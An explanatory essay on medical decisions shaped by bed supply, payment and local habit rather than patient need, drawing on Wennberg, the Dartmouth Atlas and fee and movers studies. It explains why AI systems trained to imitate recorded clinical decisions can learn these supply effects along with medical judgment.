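# Learning from expert decisions that were driven by supply rather than need

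## What is a supply-driven decision, and why would an AI system learn from one?

Doctors decide whom to admit, test and operate on partly by how much the patient stands to gain, and partly by circumstances outside the patient, such as how many beds are free, how the hospital earns its income, and what nearby colleagues usually do. A decision is supply-driven if it would have been different for the same patient had those circumstances been different. Many medical AI systems learn from records of past decisions, and those records rarely show which decisions were supply-driven. A system that learns to reproduce them may therefore learn the effects of a hospital's bed supply along with its doctors' medical judgment.

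A man in his seventies who has had heart failure for years, meaning his heart pumps too weakly for his body's demands, comes to an emergency department breathless and with swollen ankles. The doctor can increase his medication, send him home and arrange monitoring there, or admit him to a ward. Goodman and Goodman (2017), in *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*, observe that physicians who know the guidelines still often disagree about which choice is right for a particular patient. According to *Emergency department direct discharge compared to short-stay unit admission for selected patients*, the European cardiology guidelines current at the time assumed admission and gave no directions for treating acute heart failure outside hospital. Yet emergency doctors sent between 16 and 36 percent of such patients straight home, depending on the country or health system.

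Suppose the medical evidence doesn't settle whether to admit this man. If the cardiac ward has several empty beds, the doctor will probably admit him. If the ward is full and other patients are waiting, the same doctor, with the same blood results, may well send him home. Payment can also affect the decision. A hospital that earns a fee for every admission and nothing for follow-up calls has a reason to keep him, while a hospital on a fixed budget has a reason not to. And in a department where everybody admits breathless heart-failure patients, a junior doctor who discharges one will have to explain why. None of this requires bad faith. Goodman and Goodman describe the local supply of beds as "invisible to the clinician", a subtle pressure on the threshold for admission, and the doctor would probably defend each of these decisions, sincerely, as a clinical one.

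### Supply and need

Supply, in this broad sense, consists of capacity (beds, staff, machines), payment, and habit, whether one doctor's or a whole district's. Capacity can change by the hour and payment changes with a contract or a law, but a habit can last for decades and then disappear when one person is replaced. Wennberg (2005), in *Variation in Use of Medicare Services Among Regions*, retells the classic case. In the 1930s the British paediatrician J. Alison Glover found a nearly tenfold difference in tonsillectomy rates between school districts. In one of them, Hornsey Borough, the rate fell by a factor of ten within a year of a new school health officer's arrival, and it seems unlikely that the children's need for the operation had changed that much.

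Different admission rates do not by themselves prove that clinicians have different habits. In *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) studied one emergency department in Arizona where the busiest clinicians admitted from 24.3 to 39.9 percent of their patients. Telling a prediction model which clinician had the case barely improved its predictions, and the researchers conclude that the rates differed mostly because the clinicians saw different patients. The warning is fair, but the test can miss some habits. A custom that the whole department shares cannot appear as a difference between clinicians. A habit that matters only for borderline patients would also hardly change an average over tens of thousands of visits, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

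Need is harder to define than supply. *Assessing needs-based supply of physicians* (Geiger, Schang and Sundmacher, 2023) describes two rival traditions. In the first, people need care to the extent that they are ill. In the second, they need care only if some effective intervention exists, and the economist Anthony Culyer accordingly defined need as "the minimum amount of resources required to exhaust a person's capacity to benefit". When the question is about one patient and one treatment, it is simpler to leave out resources and define need as the good that one can expect the treatment to do that patient, net of harm and by the patient's own values. Benefit is the good that the treatment actually does.

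Severity of illness is a separate quantity. *Severity as a moral qualifier of malady* defines it as the gap between a person's present health and the health to aim for, and says that a person needs a treatment only if it would close some of that gap. Someone in the last stage of heart failure may be far sicker than the man in the emergency department and still have less to gain from a hospital bed. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* accepts that a very ill person may be able to gain no more than a fairly healthy one, but holds that the very ill person still has the greater need, so need has to combine severity with the capacity to benefit. That seems reasonable for deciding who should come first when there is not enough for everyone. For the narrower question of whether a decision served the patient it concerned, severity matters only to the extent that it changes what the treatment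 can do.

The clause about the patient's own values also matters. Wennberg reports a study of arthritis patients whose condition made them suitable candidates for knee surgery. A clinical checklist would have counted all of them as needing the operation, but only 14 percent preferred to have it when the researchers asked them.

### Wennberg's three categories of care

John Wennberg, a physician and epidemiologist at Dartmouth Medical School, spent decades mapping practice variation, the differences in treatment between doctors, hospitals or regions. He sorted care into three categories by what should determine how often patients get it.

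Effective care is treatment whose benefits so clearly outweigh its risks that almost every eligible patient should receive it. Wennberg's example is a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure) after a heart attack.

Preference-sensitive care involves a trade-off, and the patient's values should decide. A woman with early breast cancer can often choose between mastectomy, which removes the breast, and lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour but can mean radiation and leaves a risk that the cancer returns in the same place. In Ohio in 1992–93, 48 percent of older women with early breast cancer around Elyria had a lumpectomy, compared with 12 percent around Columbus. Wennberg doubts that differences in what the women wanted explain the gap, because trials of decision aids (materials that explain the options and help patients weigh them) found that doctors' opinions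 did not match informed patients' preferences well.

Supply-sensitive care is care whose frequency follows local capacity, because there is no firm evidence on how often to give it. Examples include admitting the man with heart failure, as well as repeat visits, scans and days in intensive care for people with chronic illness. The term came out of a comparison of Boston and New Haven, two cities with prestigious teaching hospitals. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, recount how Wennberg found that doctors in Boston used twice as many resources on their patients as doctors in New Haven, and that most of Boston's extra beds went to medical conditions for which admission was discretionary. The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Supply-Sensitive Care*, a brief from 2007, reports that a standard British handbook of medical evidence contained no references on when to hospitalise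 a patient with heart failure, chronic lung disease or cancer. Without such guidance, the number of beds strongly influences how often patients are admitted. Across 306 American regions, more than half of the variation in non-surgical admissions was associated with the number of beds.

A supply-driven decision is a choice about one patient, and it can occur in any of the three categories of care, not just supply-sensitive care. For example, a surgeon who removes a breast because that is what local surgeons do has made a supply-driven decision about preference-sensitive care.

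A supply-driven decision can give a patient too little care as well as too much. Most of Wennberg's American material on chronic illness concerns overuse, but Goodman and Goodman point out that scarce resources can also hold back effective care. *Clinical Predictors Influencing the Length of Stay in Emergency Department Patients* reports that 583 patients with acute heart failure came to the emergency department of Ramathibodi Hospital in Thailand in 2016, and that the hospital admitted 61 of them, about one in ten. In the United States the figure is over 80 percent. The article attributes the low admission rate to a shortage of beds. Some of the other patients had mild symptoms and could safely have gone home, but 239 people stayed in the emergency department for more than 24 hours, including one, presumably too ill to leave, who stayed for nine days.

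### How past decisions become training data

In a table of those Thai visits, an "admitted" column would read "no" for roughly nine patients in ten. Machine-learning developers call such a column a label, meaning the recorded quantity they train a model to predict. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026) built its label from 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals, using 1 for each admitted patient and 0 for each discharged patient. Given one admitted and one discharged patient, its best model ranks the admitted one higher about 86 percent of the time.

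The model's purpose was to give warning of coming demand for beds, and the label is right for that because a bed manager wants to know who will be admitted for whatever reason. But Dave and colleagues also write of anticipating "inpatient admission requirements", and a reader could easily take the model's output as a list of people who require admission. The label cannot support that reading. The model's inputs also include facts that have more to do with the department than with the patient, such as which of the two hospitals it was and how many people had arrived in the past hour.

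Comparisons between models and people can also treat supply-driven decisions as the right answer. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (2025), Nover, Bai and colleagues trained a model on about 1.8 million past visits in New York, then asked triage nurses to predict admissions alongside it. The model's predictions matched what the hospital did 85.4 percent of the time, and the nurses' predictions matched 81.6 percent of the time. If a nurse expected an admission but the patient went home because the ward was full, the nurse's prediction counted as an error.

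To treat patients, a system needs more than predictions. It needs a policy, which is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to an action. For example, a policy might be to admit patients who have a certain combination of symptoms, oxygen level and history. Imitation learning produces a policy from records by training it to choose what the recorded experts chose.

Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, give a small, clear example. ECMO is a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, and clinicians adjust it continually. The researchers divided the records of 78 children at a Dallas hospital into hourly slices, each described by 48 numbers. The records did not show when clinicians changed a setting, so the researchers inferred it, counting an action whenever a quantity such as the oxygen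 concentration moved by more than a threshold that physicians had set. They then trained models to predict, from a child's state in a given hour, whether the clinician would raise, lower or leave alone each of four settings. They tested the models on children not included in the training data and scored them by how well they agreed with the clinicians. They treated any disagreement as the model's error and looked for the measurements that led to it.

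Imitating the clinicians' decisions is fine if those decisions were right. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats the expert's choices as the correct answers in an ordinary prediction task. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states that this method assumes the expert acts optimally. On the hospital ward, that means assuming the people who got beds were the ones who should have had them.

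Developers mostly know that experts' recorded decisions are not always good examples to learn from. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) introduces health records as an attractive source of clinicians' behaviour but calls that behaviour inconsistent, so its method is meant to imitate only the best of it. The records are attractive partly because hospitals document millions of decisions in their ordinary work, and nobody has to run an experiment to get them.

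The deeper reason is that the ideal label, how much the patient benefits from the decision, cannot be observed. If the man with heart failure goes to the ward and recovers, nobody finds out how he would have done at home. Randomised trials get around this for groups of patients, but *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) explains that they rarely have enough participants to show how a treatment works out for each kind of patient, including side effects and personal preferences. For many decisions there is no good trial. Benefit can also be estimated from the outcomes in ordinary records, but only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and the data alone cannot show whether they do. For children on ECMO, Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues note that trying out new strategies on live patients would be unethical. The clinician's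 decision is a much more convenient label.

This is a version of the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the ends that people intend for it. The intended end here is the patient's good, but Weisenthal points out that the objective in imitation learning contains no term for it, because training rewards only resemblance to the clinicians. He imagines a medical community that prescribes statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) based only on cholesterol level. A system that imitated these doctors would do the same, regardless of what happened to the patients' hearts.

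Real clinicians care about their patients' hearts, so much of the patient's interest gets into the system indirectly, and Weisenthal grants that imitating doctors who follow the evidence passes some of it on. But their decisions also served other ends, not all of them bad. The doctor who sent the man home from a full hospital may have been keeping the last bed for someone sicker. That is a good reason, but it doesn't show whether he would have been better off on the ward. Another doctor may have admitted a similar patient because a bed was free and admission was what everyone expected. The record shows that one patient was discharged and the other admitted, but not why. Patients who got no care because of a shortage may not appear in it at all, since, as Geiger and colleagues observe, unmet need is by definition undocumented.

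## How do capacity, payment and habit change what doctors do?

Hospital records rarely give the reason for a decision, so researchers have to look for supply-driven decisions indirectly. They compare patients who appear similar but were treated in places or at times with different beds, fees or doctors, and check whether their treatment also differed. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how similar the patients really were.

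### Tonsils and the first maps

When Glover published his figures in 1938, tonsillectomy was almost a routine part of childhood. Dwyer-Hemmings (2018) writes in *‘A Wicked Operation’?* that more than 80,000 British schoolchildren had the operation in 1927. Goodman (2019) reproduces some of Glover's local rates in *The Impact of Regional Health Services Research on Health and Health Care*: 5.7 operations per 100 children in Blyth, 3.1 in Oxford, 2.2 in London and 1.0 in Cambridge. Differences in throat disease are hard to accept as the reason Oxford's rate was three times Cambridge's. Glover found that the rates did not follow poverty or any other likely sign of need, and concluded that only differences in medical opinion about when to operate could explain them.

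That is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as the list of explanations ruled out. The sudden fall in Hornsey after a new school health officer arrived is better evidence, because the comparison is between the same district before and after the change.

London County Council (1925) met a version of the problem before Glover did. It noticed that its school doctors were referring more children for enlarged tonsils and adenoids, and checked whether a change in the children explained the increase. The schools had taken in 17,000 more new entrants than the year before, and enlarged tonsils are more common in the youngest children, but this explained only about a quarter of the increase. Doctors were also referring a larger share of the children they inspected at every age.

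"Medical opinion" can include several influences. Dwyer-Hemmings describes a then-popular theory that infected tonsils spread disease through the body, which gave surgeons a medical reason to remove them. But families and insurers also commonly paid surgeons by the operation, a national insurance scheme had made surgery affordable to more families, and school inspections kept identifying new candidates. He thinks the money and the institutions mattered more than the theory. Glover's map can't be used to tell these causes apart, since a district with a high rate may have had surgeons who believed the theory more strongly, surgeons more eager for fees, or simply more places to operate.

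Tonsillectomy could also be fatal. In 1936 a healthy three-year-old in Brighton died under the anaesthetic within ten minutes, during a tonsillectomy recommended for a cold and a temperature. At the inquest, neither the coroner nor the child's father questioned the decision to operate.

Wennberg and the statistician Alan Gittelsohn made this kind of mapping more rigorous in Vermont. *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (Wennberg and Gittelsohn, 1973) found wide differences between neighbouring communities in resources, use of services and spending. Bronner and Goodman explain that the two men grouped Vermont's towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents used most. They could then divide the number of operations by an area's whole population, including people who never saw a doctor. A hospital cannot calculate this rate from its own files because they cover only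 its patients.

Wennberg had expected to find communities short of care. Instead, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*, children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury. Vermonters were much alike, and Bronner and Goodman report that use of a service tended to rise with the number of local physicians who provided it.

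People who look alike in a census may still differ in how ill they are. In small towns with only a few dozen operations a year, chance alone will push some rates far apart, so comparing the highest area with the lowest exaggerates the typical difference. Chance would not produce the link with physician numbers, but that link doesn't prove that more physicians cause more operations, because physicians may settle where there is work for them.

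### Beds

The same difficulty affects the best-known claim about hospital capacity. In 1959 the American health researchers Milton Roemer and Max Shain reported that places with more hospital beds per person also used more days of hospital care per person. Others later named this pattern Roemer's law, often shortened to "a built bed is a filled bed". Wennberg (2006), in *Variations Among Regions and Hospitals in Managing Chronic Illness*, includes the condition that most people have insurance, which the slogan leaves out. When an insurer pays for the bed, neither the doctor nor the patient has much reason to leave it empty.

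However, places with more illness may build more beds, since a sensible planner would put hospitals where the ill people are. Beds and admissions would then rise together even if the number of beds had no effect on doctors' decisions.

The Dartmouth researchers compared hip-fracture admissions with non-surgical admissions to test other explanations for the link between beds and admissions. Practically everyone who breaks a hip is in severe pain, cannot walk, gets a clear diagnosis from an X-ray and goes into hospital, so neither the patient nor the doctor has much to decide. The Dartmouth Atlas Project found no correlation between hip-fracture admissions and beds, in the same regions where non-surgical admissions closely followed the bed supply. If people in regions with many beds were quicker to use hospitals for everything, or if those regions counted admissions differently, hip-fracture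 admissions should have risen with the number of beds too.

This is good evidence that beds matter only where doctors have discretion. It does not fully answer the objection, though, because hip fracture rates reflect falls and weak bones. A region with an ordinary number of hip fractures could still have an unusual amount of heart failure, and it might have built its beds to treat that.

Wennberg tried to control for differences in illness by looking only at people who had died. In their last six months, patients spent about six days in hospital in some regions and about three weeks in others. Within New York State, the average was 20.0 days in Manhattan and 10.6 in Rochester. Wennberg argued that all of these patients had the same prognosis, since all of them died. This argument is flawed because doctors do not know during treatment which patients will die within six months, and because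 the comparison leaves out very sick patients whom a hospital saved. A cancer patient and a stroke patient who both die within six months may also differ in how likely they are to need hospital care.

A more convincing approach is to compare the same place when it has different numbers of free beds. Seth Freedman did this for neonatal intensive care units, the wards for premature and very ill newborns, in *Capacity and Utilization in Health Care* (2016). The number of empty cots in a unit varies from day to day with the number of recent arrivals. A baby born today doesn't affect that number, and the health of the local population doesn't change overnight. Freedman found that free cots made little or no difference to whether the sickest infants were admitted, but led to more admissions among babies whose birth weights left the decision more to judgement.

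That deals with the planner, because nobody builds a ward in response to Tuesday's births. It also fits the hip-fracture pattern. The design does have a narrower reach than Roemer's law. It measures what a doctor does when an existing unit is fuller or emptier than usual, and it cannot show what happens over ten years in a town that builds a second unit, hires staff for it and has to cover the cost. Nor can it show whether the additional babies were better off. (Researchers also use the number of free beds as a tool for answering that question, since it changes who gets treated for reasons unrelated to the patient.)

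Capacity does not affect every decision about care. Duell, Koolman and Portrait (2017), in *Practice variation in the Dutch long‐term care*, examined nearly 3.4 million applications for long-term care in the Netherlands, made by 1.4 million people between 2010 and 2013. An independent national body decided who was entitled to a place in an institution, using criteria set by the health ministry. The regional offices that bought the care could get more money if their budgets ran out. After adjusting for the applicants' health, age and home circumstances, the researchers found differences of at most 3 percent between the 32 regions, and the local supply of care facilities explained only a small part of these differences.

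The 3 percent estimate of supply's influence may be somewhat too low. The researchers treated every difference that their list of patient characteristics could explain as legitimate, but the list included care the person was already receiving, which may itself have depended on what was available nearby. The estimate also leaves out people who never applied, perhaps because they knew of no local home with a free place. Even so, the contrast with American hospital admissions is large. The Dutch assessors did not run the beds and did not have to fill them or find one that night. This separation and the written criteria probably explain much of the difference.

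### Payment

A patient with chest pain usually cannot tell whether he needs a scan, so he asks a doctor, who may earn money from it. Doctors may use their greater knowledge to persuade patients to have more care than they would choose if they knew what the doctors know. Economists call this supplier-induced demand. In one version of the theory, doctors have a target income and recommend more treatment when their earnings fall below it.

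Researchers have disputed for decades whether this happens on any scale. Early tests compared areas and found more surgery where there were more surgeons. But surgeons may move to where patients want surgery, and a patient with a surgeon nearby, who waits and travels less, might reasonably accept an operation he would otherwise have skipped. The statistical corrections for these effects were not reliable. David Dranove and Paul Wehner illustrated the problem in 1994 in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, where they applied a standard test for induced demand to births and got the implausible result that a larger supply of obstetricians causes more births.

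Part of the dispute is about doctors' motives, which are not very important to what a machine can learn from past decisions. Induced demand, as economists define it, requires the doctor to steer patients away from what they would want if they were well informed. A surgeon who sincerely believes in an operation, but came to believe in it while it paid well, may make supply-driven decisions without inducing demand in this sense.

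Childbirth also provides better evidence. In *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (1996), Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings studied the effect of the fall in American birth rates during the 1970s. Fewer births meant less income for obstetricians, and a caesarean paid more than an ordinary delivery. Caesareans increased more in states where the birth rate fell further. Comparing each state with its own past removes permanent differences between states, and the pattern held after checks on several other explanations. But obstetrics changed in many ways in those years, and this kind of study cannot rule out that the pattern came from another change that spread fastest where births were falling fastest.

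Evidence also comes from patients whom doctors cannot easily persuade, such as mothers who are physicians. These mothers are about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, and only about a quarter of that gap comes from their choosing different doctors or hospitals. Financial incentives affect how doctors treat other mothers but hardly affect how they treat physician mothers. One would expect this if information protects patients, although physicians may also want different things from other mothers.

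The most informative study of fees uses a change that was unrelated to patients' health. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays doctors more where rents and wages are higher. In 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89, mostly for administrative reasons. This raised fees in some counties, by 1.8 percent on average, and lowered them in others, by 1.5 percent on average. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used insurance claims from 1993 to 2005 to measure how doctors responded.

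Most of the gains were rural and most of the losses urban, so simply comparing winners and losers would have confused the effects of the fee change with those of other rural changes. Clemens and Gottlieb therefore compared similar counties in different states. For example, Wisconsin went from eight payment areas to one, while neighbouring Minnesota had a single area throughout, so rural Minnesota suggests what would have happened in rural Wisconsin without the change. Before 1997, care was not growing faster in the counties that later gained than elsewhere.

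On average, a 2 percent rise in fees led to about 3 percent more care per patient. For each 1 percent rise in fees, care rose by 0.8 percent in the first two years, by 2.0 percent in the next two and by 1.5 percent after that. The last figure is rather uncertain, with a margin of error running from roughly zero to 3 percent. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and it is the opposite of what American budget officials had assumed. They expected doctors to make up for 30 to 50 percent of a fee cut by providing more care.

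Clemens and Gottlieb explain the result with a model of a doctor who cares about both income and patients. In simplified form, the doctor keeps supplying care up to the point where

*r* − *c* + *αb* = *m*

Here *r* is the fee for one more unit of care, *c* is the cost of providing it, *b* is its health benefit to the patient, *α* is the weight the doctor gives that benefit, and *m* is the burden of the extra work. Only *b* relates to the patient's need. If the fee goes up, the doctor can also treat people who stand to gain less.

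How many more people doctors treat when fees rise depends on how quickly the benefit falls from one patient to the next. Once surgeons have repaired every broken hip, no one is left to benefit from another repair, so a higher fee changes little. But many people with slightly cloudy sight would each gain something from cataract surgery, so a small rise in the fee can lead surgeons to operate on many more of them. The claims roughly fit this pattern. About two-thirds of the additional care came from relatively elective services, which made up only a third of all care, while dialysis and cancer procedures barely increased.

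The model also shows why the amount of care is a poor guide to need. Doctors may provide a lot of treatment when the benefit is large and the fee is modest, or when the benefit is modest and the fee is generous, and someone who sees only the treatment cannot tell which.

Fees also affect equipment. If a practice spends half of each fee on providing the service, a 2 percent rise in fees increases its profit on each service by 4 percent. Once it has bought an MRI scanner, each additional scan costs it almost nothing, so the same rise is worth more. Clemens and Gottlieb found modest evidence that higher fees led doctors other than radiologists to provide more MRI scans. Payment had in effect turned into capacity, and a scanner presumably keeps influencing decisions about back pain long after the fee that justified buying it has changed.

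The merger of payment areas makes it very unlikely that changes in illness produced the result, but it does not show which patients got the additional care. The number of patients did not change, and the number of services hardly did. The average intensity of each service, measured by billing codes, rose. Some of that increase was surely more elaborate treatment, but a practice can also bill the same visit under a more intensive code.

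Fees may change where a test appears in the data. Yuan, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of financial incentives on hospital-cardiologist integration and cardiac test location*, note that Medicare cut its fees for heart tests in cardiologists' offices from about 2006, but not for the same tests in hospital outpatient departments. This gave hospitals a reason to buy cardiologists' practices and move the tests to those departments.

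Some Dutch hospital doctors earn a fee for each treatment, while others earn a salary. Douven, Mocking and Mosca (2015), in *The effect of physician remuneration on regional variation in hospital treatments*, studied about 1.7 million records from 2006 to 2009, covering nine treatments in some 3,000 postcode areas. More people had operations in areas where more patients saw doctors who earned fees. The effect was strong for cataracts and tonsils, but there was none for hip fractures.

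Dutch doctors had some choice over how they were paid, and Douven and colleagues acknowledge that the more entrepreneurial ones may have chosen fees. In that case, the study partly measures differences between doctors rather than the effect of paying the same doctor differently. This would matter a lot to a minister considering putting all doctors on a salary, but it matters less for interpreting the records, because neither a doctor's commercial temperament nor the fee is a fact about the patient.

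Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection but are less realistic. *Distribution of monetary incentives in health insurance scheme influences acupuncture treatment choices* describes one with 50 doctors of Korean medicine. Half worked under fee-for-service and half under capitation, a fixed sum per patient regardless of how much treatment the patient gets. The two groups prescribed similar numbers of treatments when no money was at stake, but the capitation group prescribed fewer than the other group once it was. *Looking inside the lab*, a review of such experiments, generally found the same effect, though weaker than simple theory predicts. The doctors also considered how ill the patients were, and some doctors were more altruistic than others.

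Fixed payments also affect care. In 1983 Medicare stopped paying hospitals for each service and began paying a set amount for each admission, based on the diagnosis. Douven and colleagues note that total hospital days fell sharply. *More work means less pay* reports interviews with physicians in Nanjing, where one department head said that, under a similar system, critically ill patients cost more than the hospital receives for them. Doctors described pressure to avoid such patients at hospitals that passed the surplus or loss on to their incomes, while those at a hospital that absorbed the losses said they could concentrate on the medicine.

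German cancer doctors interviewed for *Financial influences and the primacy of patient welfare* reported a strong incentive to hold back newly approved drugs that insurers did not yet pay for, even when they thought the drugs would help. Some gave them anyway. The interviews show that doctors can sometimes recognize this pressure and that payment can keep care from the people with the most to gain, but they cannot show how often any of this happens.

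### Habit

*Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* describes a 1930s study in which the American Child Health Association examined 1,000 schoolchildren in New York. Of these, 61 percent had already had their tonsils removed. School doctors examined the rest and recommended surgery for some. Other doctors then examined the children the first group had passed as healthy and recommended surgery for some of them too. After a third examination, only 65 children had neither had their tonsils removed nor been recommended for surgery.

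The group shrank from about 390 children to 65 in three rounds, so the doctors must have recommended the operation for an average of 45 percent of the children each time. If they had been applying a fixed standard, the second and third rounds should have found almost nobody. They seem instead to have assumed that a certain share of any group needs the operation, or to have been guessing. Either way, their recommendations contained little information about the child's throat.

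Modern data also show large differences between doctors. Emergency departments are useful for comparing them because patients generally see whoever is on duty. *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, 2017) compared emergency doctors within the same American hospitals. The quarter of doctors who prescribed opioid painkillers most often did so at 24.1 percent of visits, compared with 7.3 percent for the quarter who prescribed them least often. Patients do not arrive entirely at random, since a doctor who works nights sees different injuries, but shift patterns are very unlikely to explain a threefold difference. By contrast, the Arizona study of admissions found that differences between patients explained most of the variation between clinicians. Habit probably affects prescriptions more than admissions,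 because colleagues and ward staff also have to accept an admission.

Surgeons across a whole district can share habits, which Wennberg calls surgical signatures. He compares three neighbouring regions in Florida. In Fort Myers, surgeons replaced knees at 1.48 times the national average, replaced hips at 1.45 times and operated on backs at 1.67 times. In Tampa, all three rates were slightly below the national average. Bradenton's back-surgery rate was 1.66 times the national average, almost as high as in Fort Myers, but its knee-replacement rate was only 12 percent above average.

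Across the country, Wennberg found no correlation between the supply of orthopaedic surgeons and the rates of these operations. His explanation is that orthopaedic surgeons can fill a week with knees, backs, wrists or sports injuries, and tend to concentrate on whatever they believe in. Capacity is therefore a poor predictor of who gets a new hip, though it strongly affects hospital admissions for heart failure. A correction for local supply that counted only beds and surgeons would miss the influence of surgeons' beliefs.

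Doctors often have reasons for their habits. Bronner and Goodman describe how Wennberg and physicians in Maine tried to find out why surgeons operated on enlarged prostates more often in some communities than in others. Some doctors believed in operating early to prevent trouble later. Others believed in operating only to relieve symptoms the patient couldn't live with. Both groups could defend what they did, and a man's chance of an operation depended on which view prevailed where he lived.

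In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, tested whether places with high rates of a procedure also had a larger share of unjustified ones, as they might if bad habits caused the high rates. They asked panels of expert physicians to rate a long list of clinical situations by whether a procedure's expected benefit exceeded its risks, and then compared patients' charts with the ratings. Mark Chassin and colleagues (1987) applied this method to three procedures in *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations in the Use of Health Care Services?* They judged 17 percent of coronary angiographies (X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries) inappropriate, along with 17 percent of endoscopies of the upper gut and 32 percent of operations to clear the carotid artery in the neck. These proportions were high, but they differed too little between high-use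 and low-use areas to explain the gap in rates.

Suppose that surgeons in one town operate on 10 people in every thousand, surgeons in another operate on 20, and a fifth of the operations in each town are inappropriate. The second town then has 10 more operations per thousand people, of which only two are inappropriate. The panel would have approved the other eight. This is hard to reconcile with the view that practice variation comes mainly from surgeons in some places operating on people who should never have had surgery.

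It is much less of a problem for the claim that the decisions were supply-driven. The RAND panels judged whether an operation was reasonable, and for many patients both operating and waiting are reasonable, so local custom can determine which happens while doctors stay within the guidelines. The ratings also left out patients' preferences, which matter a great deal if most suitable candidates would rather not have surgery, as with Wennberg's arthritis patients. And the eight additional patients might have been people whom the first town was wrongly leaving untreated, since the charts alone cannot show which town had the better rate.

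*The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (David Molitor, 2018) examined whether habits stay with doctors or change with where they work, by following American cardiologists who moved from one region to another. It measured how often they treated heart-attack patients with cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries to find a blockage. Before moving, cardiologists from the same region used the procedure at similar rates, whether they were going to a region that used it a lot or a little. Their rates diverged after they moved. For every percentage point by which the new region's rate was higher or lower than the old one's, a cardiologist's own rate rose or fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points, nearly all of it within the first year.

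Cardiologists who move change how they practise surprisingly quickly. If practice style came mostly from training and conviction, one would expect it to persist after a move, or at least to fade slowly. Molitor concludes that the environment accounts for 60 to 80 percent of the regional differences in what cardiologists do, which leaves a smaller part that doctors take with them. "Environment" here includes both the hospital's catheterisation laboratory and the opinions of colleagues, so the study cannot separate capacity from local custom. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the new hospital from that of its patients, who may differ from the doctor's previous ones, so economists have also studied patients who move.

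## How much of the variation comes from patients, and does the extra care help them?

In 2010 Medicare spent $14,423 on its average enrollee in Miami and $7,819 on its average enrollee in Minneapolis, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Older people in Miami may have been sicker or wanted more treatment, or Miami's doctors and hospitals may have given more care to the same kind of patient. People who move between the two cities can help distinguish these explanations, because they have new doctors but the same health and preferences.

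### Patients who move

Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, applied this idea to Medicare claims from 1998 to 2008. Their sample had 2.5 million patients aged 65 or over, about half a million of whom moved once between America's 306 hospital regions. They removed regional differences in Medicare's prices, so their figures measure the amount of care, in dollars at uniform prices. Their model is

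*y*ᵢⱼₜ = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + *τ*ₜ + *x*ᵢₜ*β* + *ε*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *y* is the logarithm of the care that patient *i*, living in region *j*, received in year *t*. The patient effect *α* covers what stays with the patient, mainly lasting health and preferences, and the place effect *γ* covers what changes with the region. The other terms account for the calendar year (*τ*), the patient's age and the time before or after a move (*xβ*), and chance (*ε*). Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so doubling a patient's care adds 0.69 to *y* whether it starts from $1,000 or $10,000. Place's share of the gap between two regions is the difference in their *γ* divided by the difference in their average *y*.

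Suppose the average patient gets $10,000 of care a year in one region and $5,000 in another, a gap of 0.69 in natural logs. A woman who gets $12,000 of care in the first region moves to the second. If the whole gap came from place, her care would halve to $6,000, leaving her 20 percent above her neighbours, as she was before. If the whole gap came from patients, she would still get $12,000. If her care fell to about $8,500, its logarithm would drop by 0.35, or half the gap, so place would account for half.

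One patient's change in care proves little, because she might break a hip the year after she moves. Averaging over many movers evens out such accidents, but moving itself may also change how much care people get, wherever they go, and movers' care did rise on average. Comparing moves in both directions can separate this effect from the effect of the region. Suppose the difference between a high-use and a low-use region changes a patient's log use by 0.35, and moving itself adds 0.10 for everyone. People going from the high-use region to the low-use one will show a fall of 0.25, and people going the other way a rise of 0.45. Half the difference between those two changes is 0.35, the effect of the region alone.

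As a check, Finkelstein and colleagues ran an event study, which followed movers year by year and measured how much of the gap between the old region and the new one their care had closed. Movers' care closed almost none of the gap before the move, about half of it at the move, and almost no more for up to nine years afterward. Moves to high-use regions changed care by about as much as moves to low-use regions.

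In the full model, patients account for 47 percent of the gap between regions above and below the median, with a margin of error from about 41 to 52 percent. Comparisons between more extreme groups of regions give 39 to 44 percent. The usual summary is that 40 to 50 percent of the regional variation comes from patients. The estimate for the gap between Miami and Minneapolis is lower, at 30 percent, and less precise.

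The result depends somewhat on whether spending is measured in logs or dollars. In logs, a rise from $500 to $1,000 counts as much as one from $20,000 to $40,000, so people who use little care get a lot of weight. When the results are converted to dollars, the same model implies that equalizing the mix of patients across regions would shrink the regional gap by only 27 percent, while equalizing the place effect would shrink it by 72 percent. Differences between patients may therefore explain less of the variation in expensive care.

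Patients also explain much more of the regional variation in some services than in others. They account for 71 percent of the regional gap in whether people visit an emergency room, but only 9 percent of the gap in the number of diagnostic tests. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that this is because patients usually decide for themselves whether to go to an emergency room, while doctors order the tests.

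### When the movers design could mislead

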